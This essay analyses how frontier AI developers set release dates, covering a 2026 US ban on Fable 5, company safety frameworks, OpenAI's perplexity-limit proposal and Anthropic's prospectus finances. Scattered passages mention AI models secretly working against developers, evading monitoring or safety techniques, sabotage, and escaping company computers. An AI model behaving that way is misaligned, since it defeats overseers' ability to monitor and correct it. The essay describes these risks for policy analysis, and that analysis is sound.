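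On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, citing national security. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer. Eleven days later the government was still debating how Anthropic should release them, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2.

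None of the four explanations for developers' choices fits the June shutdown well. Anthropic had run its tests, added safeguards and judged Fable 5 ready, but the government disagreed within three days. Both sides looked at the same technique and reached opposite conclusions about whether it made the model too dangerous. Axios described widespread confusion in the industry about how to measure AI risk, which would make such disagreements hard to settle.

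The delay also harmed safety. In the same month, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. Attackers could keep using GLM-5.2 while defenders who had lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to work without them.

Governments had influenced release dates before, usually less directly. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, compared releases there with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays have generally become less common, perhaps because companies now have more experience with compliance. They rarely affected the best models. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late, although European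 software developers could use the model from the start.

### The gap between internal and public models

A developer's public models can be far less capable than the ones its staff already use. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 while Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 but still performed well below Mythos Preview. Some of this gap was deliberate, since Anthropic had experimented with ways to weaken Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training.

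Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got a version of it, which is unusual. Developers do not normally reveal a model when their staff start using it, so outsiders cannot calculate how long staff usually have a model before the public does. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed models by four months, but that estimate covers only closed models that people can test, and developers' internal models may be further ahead.

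Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post from November, that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI feared what their unreleased models could do. These fears are weak evidence of the size of the gap between released and unreleased models, but they fit with the companies' decisions to hold models back after July 2026.

A longer gap can mean that a developer has become more careful about public release. It can also mean that a more dangerous model spends longer inside the company, where staff may be using it before outside evaluators have finished their work, as OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.5 shows. Six months of testing before release is safer for the public than six days. But the extra months help with risks that begin with internal use, such as a model escaping from the company's computers, only if the developer restricts its staff's use of the model during testing.

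## What company safety policies say about thresholds and rivals

The other leading AI developers have safety frameworks similar to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. These frameworks describe how companies intend to decide about testing, internal use and release. They are weaker evidence of how companies do decide, because each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it.

### What triggers safeguards and who decides

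Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names four abilities that call for stronger safeguards: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones, carrying out serious sabotage inside an important organisation, and automating AI research. For each ability, Anthropic describes what the whole industry should do but commits itself only to its own plans, which it describes separately.

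Anthropic's recommendations for all companies differ most from its own commitments when it comes to models that can automate research. It thinks any company with such a model should make a strong argument that even the best-equipped governments could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself, but it does promise ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical AI development and tougher attacks to test its own safeguards.

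Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and may go ahead. They approve a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every new model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

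The officer must also ensure that safety work gets "sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't set an amount. Until October 2024, it required Anthropic to use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance out of it during testing. The company dropped the figure because specific methods can become outdated, and its testers now have to match the effort they expect from attackers. This may be a better aim, since attackers won't limit themselves to 1%, but an auditor could check a percentage more easily than a guess about attackers' effort.

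OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to the "High" and "Critical" levels of capability and leaves decisions to the company's leaders. It does not set a safety budget.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 that also left safety spending unspecified. Google DeepMind's February framework calls for a response plan when a model approaches a "critical capability level", and internal councils approve the plan. The company warned that its adoption of these rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, senior managers stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of several catastrophes. A rival's release can also affect this decision, because an ability available elsewhere is no longer unique.

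xAI came closest to a fixed yardstick. In August 2025 it set limits for release: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on dangerous subjects, and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases of a standard test. Such numbers are easy to check, but a model that meets them can still be dangerous. If a model answers 4% of dangerous requests, someone who tries 50 different wordings has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

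### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, paired levels of capability with required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

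Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety policy. Under the old rule, as Semafor describes it, the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. A board member wrote that the new approach avoided tying the company "to the mast". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

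Anthropic argued in its safety policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable for a company that is more careful than its rivals, but every company can make it. If three developers each believe the other two are less careful, none pauses, even if all three would prefer a general pause. According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about whether one company could slow down alone.

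Some defenders of the change pointed out that such policies had always had escape clauses. Critics replied that a promise to delay "if needed" is hard to read as a promise to delay only if rivals do too. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told TIME he worried that without a clear threshold, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This happened with the space shuttle, whose engineers accepted a little more O-ring damage after each flight.

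The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before Anthropic gave up its threshold for automating AI research as a trigger, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was the behaviour of rivals, and both this and the growing difficulty could have played a part. Its public log of revisions records no pause under the old promise, so outsiders cannot know what the company would have done if keeping the promise had required a significant sacrifice.

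### What Anthropic promises now

In place of the old promise, Anthropic made commitments that depend on what its rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | As long as necessary, unless it loses its lead |
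| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed these rivals' overall efforts to reduce risk | Until it does so |
| Strong evidence shows that one rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Under these commitments, Anthropic would not have to delay because of a model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate AI research. Anthropic separately plans not to weaken its existing safeguards against such weapons.

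Such a policy makes a company's safety commitment depend on what its rivals do. A conditional promise is not necessarily weaker than an unconditional one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, each firm can hold back because it expects the other to match what it does, while a firm that will pause whatever happens gives its rival no reason to pause too.

But Anthropic's conditions are hard to meet. The promise to match careful rivals applies only if *all* the relevant rivals are careful. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Anthropic also needs good evidence about models that other companies keep secret, and it expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a commitment applies.

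Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July without restoring the promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must see the complete Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance saw it.

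### OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements

OpenAI included a clause about rivals in its framework ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

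Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company was signalling that none of its statements about safety were "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw it as a sign that a race to the bottom was speeding up.

The condition about overall risk gives some protection against such a race, but perhaps not much. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model creates a 2% yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise this to 2.1%. OpenAI could reasonably call the increase small. But if ten developers reasoned the same way, the risk would rise to about 3%.

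OpenAI's requirements apply by default whatever its rivals do, but the company may loosen them if a rival is careless. Anthropic starts with its own plans and may have to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind. A single careless competitor could therefore free either company from its stricter standard. If OpenAI loosens its requirements for this reason, the public will find out as long as the company keeps its promise to announce it. Anthropic has to discuss its competitors in its Risk Report if it relies on the same kind of argument about high risks.

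### Why thresholds still require judgement

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's original policy specified the tests in advance. Since October 2024, the policy has instead required the company to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests may miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early. The company also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, because its researchers could not confidently predict how close a model was to danger.

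Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research still leaves much to judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In its example, compute and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, which makes combined progress ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, making it 81-fold.

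To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. Even a large contribution from AI may not count. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, from one threefold gain a year to two, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

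Showing that a danger is absent is harder still, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers did it badly. When Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold, it admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

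Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, summarizes its main conclusions in words, without probabilities. It calls the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons low but with "substantial uncertainty". Such terms can cover very different estimates. NASA's managers and engineers could both have called the risk of losing a shuttle low, though their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the benefits of its work to society outweighed the risks, because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

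### Whether the policies changed any decisions

A safety policy affects a decision only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. The best evidence of a policy having this effect is probably OpenAI's treatment of Astra. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This made Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

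OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in in July even without the threshold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the changes as not only a response to the break-in but part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable. By August it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that partly dated from 2023.

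A company that commits to a fixed standard should not change it when it starts to constrain the company. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible because a team that repeats its tests every three months has little time to improve them. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model.

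Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, partly to make sure safety work gets resources when it conflicts with commercial priorities. By April 2026 it had started the security projects it listed and finished a report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. This progress doesn't show what the company would have done without the roadmap. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

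### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. The two-page document lets the companies decide which risks are acceptable, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls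 work as intended without establishing that they are strict enough.

An auditor's access also limits what they can establish. Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is unusually clear evidence of one developer copying another's public commitment.

OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November with four organisations, offered less. According to thezvi, they are short pilots without access to the company's internal chat, and evaluators can speak only to certain staff. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed.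 Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy, which is what outsiders most need to know about these frameworks. Transluce may come closer to doing this in a second assessment planned for early 2027, when it expects to learn how test results affect release decisions.

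OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to, and that Altman had retreated from his promise. Thezvi agreed that the access falls well short of the promise but welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them.

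### A minimum share of compute

Evaluators with enough access could check whether a company follows a rule about spending. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk estimates Gan used, has proposed minimum compute shares. A minimum share for safety would be a fixed standard, and unlike OpenAI's 20% promise of 2023, the amount of compute it requires could grow with the company's total.

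A minimum share of compute for safety would work only if auditors could measure that share accurately. If Dean and Larsen's error of about 6% means six percentage points of all compute, a developer measured at 15% could be devoting anywhere from 9% to 21% to safety. To be sure that developers met a 15% minimum, a regulator would have to require a measured share of 21%. The regulator would also need a rule for counting work that improves both safety and capability, or companies could meet the minimum by relabelling existing projects.

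### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Shared standards would also keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

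The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places in a text, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers are better.

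In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the loss of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula above does, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI better, for example by finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

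A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute because it would account for more efficient training methods, at least when they affect pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report.

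Pachocki acknowledged that companies train and test on different data, which makes their numbers hard to compare. OpenAI measured its numbers on its internal code, and InfoCom noted that outsiders therefore cannot verify them. Because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, small improvements in loss may come to represent large gains in ability.

A more basic problem is where to set the limit. Pachocki values perplexity because new abilities appear as it falls, but he says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Developers could therefore agree to stop at 0.70 without knowing whether the danger begins at 0.72 or 0.65. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

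Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's models by their loss and by Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

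| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Thezvi similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

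Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat on a pretraining limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His last objection is that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

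Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add embedded auditors and tests of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would detect progress that doesn't show up in perplexity. It would also require the judgement that a single number was meant to replace, because someone would have to decide what to do when one measure meets the criterion for a pause and another does not.

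He also recommends waiting before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after training each such model, and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anyone with access to the company's records could check how long it waited. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic exempts safety work from the wait and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

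## What company accounts and investor documents say about the cost of delay

A developer that delays a release gives up money. Outsiders could only guess how much until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus and its later amendments show what the company earns and owes, and what it told investors about safety, so readers can at least partly test cost-of-capital reasoning on a real developer.

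### What Anthropic earns, spends and owes

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion. Compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same period of 2025, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or about 57% of revenue.

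Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* points out that the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but most of that is also an accounting charge. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that backers such as Amazon and Google had lent Anthropic money that would later convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of this debt, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

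At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of the year. Lenders still see some risk, since its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

The risk comes largely from what Anthropic has promised to spend. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports commitments of $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months. A later version of the filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030 (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). These figures imply average payments of nearly $120 billion a year after the first 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals $68 billion at an annual rate, so its revenue has to grow by about 70%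 just to cover those payments.

Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts early. Its deal with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic can end that deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But its $110 billion contract with Amazon runs until 2036, and Anthropic owes that money whether or not it uses the chips.

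### The price of six weeks

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and delays its release by six weeks. The calculation below assumes that the model ties up $10 billion, that this money costs 8.5% a year (the yield on Anthropic's junior debt), and that releasing it would raise quarterly revenue by 10%. The $10 billion and the 10% are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

Financing: $10 billion × 0.085 × 6/52 ≈ $0.1 billion

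Lost sales: $16.96 billion × 0.10 × 6/13 ≈ $0.8 billion

The result is the same with $16.8 billion, the preliminary revenue figure in Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*.

Financing is the smaller part of the cost of delay. Even at 30% a year, financing $10 billion over the delay would cost only about $0.35 billion, so a developer's interest rate is a poor guide to how long it can afford to wait. The $10 billion is probably too high for one model. Anthropic told investors that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power in the third quarter, which puts its spending on all its compute that quarter at about $10 billion.

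The lost profit would depend on whether Anthropic had already paid for the compute needed to serve the extra customers. If it had, nearly all of the $0.8 billion in lost sales would be lost profit. If it had to buy more compute, and earned $1.70 in sales for each dollar spent on it, the lost profit would be a little over $0.3 billion.

Which of these is closer depends on how much of the chip capacity is in use. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. A new model released during such a shortage mostly takes chips away from older models, so delaying it costs less, unless customers would pay much more for it. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a delay is expensive if the chips arrive on time but the model meant to use them is late.

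The compute bill does not add to the cost of the delay, because Anthropic will owe about $8 billion in an average six-week period over the next year whether or not it releases the model. If some of the chips stand idle, Anthropic loses the revenue they would have earned, but the calculation already includes that under lost sales. Because the contracts are fixed, Anthropic's costs stay the same when its revenue falls. The company warned that slower growth could strain its finances and make it more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

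The largest cost of a six-week delay may come from customers who leave for a rival's better model and don't return. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and five customers provided roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. If a customer of average size among those five left for a single quarter, Anthropic would lose about $0.85 billion in sales, slightly more than it would lose in the whole six-week example. Nobody can calculate the expected cost, because nobody knows how likely a short delay is to drive customers away.

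| Cost of holding a model for six weeks | Estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | About $0.1 billion | The money tied up and the return investors require |
| Lost sales | About $0.8 billion | How much the model would add to revenue |
| Fixed compute contracts | No separate figure | Whether chips stand idle, and how close the company is to default |
| A lost lead | Unknown | What rivals release, and whether customers come back |

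The accounts narrow down only one input to the formula for the best release date, the weekly cost of delay. The first two costs come to about $0.15 billion a week, compared with the $0.1 billion assumed earlier. Using the higher figure in the earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion harm shortens the best wait from 11.5 weeks to about 9.5. Doubling the assumed effect on sales would shorten it further, to about 6.5 weeks.

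### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, or that it would recognise every ability it should restrict. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company expects it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned with human intentions, because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. The models also do a growing part of its safety research, so a flaw in them could undermine the research meant to detect it.

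Anthropic acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). A prospectus lists the ways investors could lose money without ranking them, so it cannot show whether the risk of moving too fast or too slowly matters more when Anthropic sets a release date.

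Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk, since shareholders find it harder to sue over something they knew about. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that long lists are common. Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's list was. Nolan thought it might contain the wildest warnings ever from a company going public, while thezvi complained that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

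The clearest statement about the return on safety spending comes from the September draft of Anthropic's IPO filing. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reported that the company called its safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but also said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI systems. Both statements can be true, because the return may depend on the kind of safety work. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its customers' data, so preventing leaks may earn a commercial return. It is harder to get the bank to pay for work that prevents a model from escaping during a test.

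Enforcing its terms of service costs Anthropic revenue. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking those terms, probably including other laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic told investors that it had substantially reduced this copying in the third quarter, so it was prepared to lose some sales. But it also had a commercial motive, because models trained this way compete with Claude.

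### What it would take to price the benefit

To apply a hurdle rate to safety work, a company would have to estimate the work's return. Suppose the six-week delay costs $0.9 billion and might prevent a harm that would cost $100 billion. If Anthropic bore the full cost of the harm, the delay would break even if it lowered the probability of the harm by 0.9 percentage points. If Anthropic bore only a tenth of the cost, the delay would have to lower the probability by nine percentage points.

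Discounting would barely reduce the value of preventing a harm that might happen within months, but it would matter much more for research on dangers that are years away. At 8.5% a year, preventing $1 billion of harm ten years from now is worth about $440 million today. At 15.7%, the average hurdle rate that Gormsen and Huber found, it is worth about $230 million. A developer that used such a rate would therefore prefer testing its current models to studying how to control much stronger ones. OpenAI's leaders expressed the same preference after the Superalignment team broke up, but they did not justify it by discounting.

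A company might use insurance premiums as an outside estimate of what the harm would cost. If insurers charged $500 million to cover a model released today and $200 million to cover it after six more weeks of testing, the developer would know the extra testing was worth at least $300 million to it. Insurers may not offer a price for the worst harms. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

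It is not known whether any developer makes this kind of calculation privately. Companies usually keep such analyses internal, and a prospectus would not have to include them. Anthropic describes its returns as unclear, which suggests that any such calculation would be very rough at best.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public good. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Experts say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

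Law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to accept it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. The difference is probably smaller for a release date, because directors of ordinary companies have broad discretion over when to launch a product. They could defend a six-week delay as protecting the company's reputation.

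The legal form therefore allows Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it to. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" for the company's public aim 42 times, and that the company warns investors it may not achieve that aim. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so this legal form cannot explain differences between the two companies' decisions.

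Voting power probably matters more. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. Each founder can sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing their say. A founder who did so would lose only a fiftieth as much money as before if a delay hurt the share price, which might make caution easier. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is due to choose most of the directors, but thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

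### Rivals with other sources of money

If the cost of capital set release dates, developers that can fund themselves more cheaply would wait longer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can pay for its models with profits from its large business in advertising and other services. In the third quarter of 2025, its profit also included $10.7 billion in gains on its investments, partly from its stake in Anthropic (NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*). A six-week delay that cost $0.9 billion would hardly threaten Alphabet.

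OpenAI is harder to assess because it has not published a prospectus. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 and aims to list in 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian report. Microsoft, which owned 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, has disclosed some information, including that OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's quarterly income by $3.1 billion. Although OpenAI has no share price to protect yet, it needs to impress investors before it lists.

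Yet Google DeepMind gave outside evaluators no more time than OpenAI, which gave them two to three weeks. This is slight evidence against cost-of-capital reasoning, since Alphabet could presumably have afforded a longer evaluation, but the comparison covers only one model from each company.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, also had money from other businesses and from its own share sale in June. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that SpaceX lost $4.2 billion in 2024 and 2025 combined, while Anthropic lost more than $50 billion. Accounting charges on convertible debt probably inflate Anthropic's figure. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave xAI a much lower mark for risk assessment than Anthropic, so being better able to afford a delay does not seem to make a developer more careful.

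SpaceX and Google are also among Anthropic's largest suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and roughly the same amount to SpaceX. When it holds back a model, it keeps paying both companies for chips and may lose some customers to their models. If all developers agreed to slow down, Anthropic would avoid losing those customers but would still have to pay for the chips.

### Whether the stock market makes waiting harder

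Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which is likely to increase the pressure to release models. Investors now see its results every quarter, and its growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. An attendee at an investor presentation said the company expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. If a model that would add 10% to third-quarter revenue were delayed from December to January, that rate would be about $7 billion lower on 31 December. Investors could then see a delay that costs $0.8 billion in sales as a missed target.

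The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A company in that position may find it awkward to ask for more patience to run further tests.

Founder control does not remove this pressure entirely. OpenAI's board had no duty to increase profits when it fired Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the campaign to bring him back by Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Anthropic's employees have a similar interest in its share price, as the company has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding.

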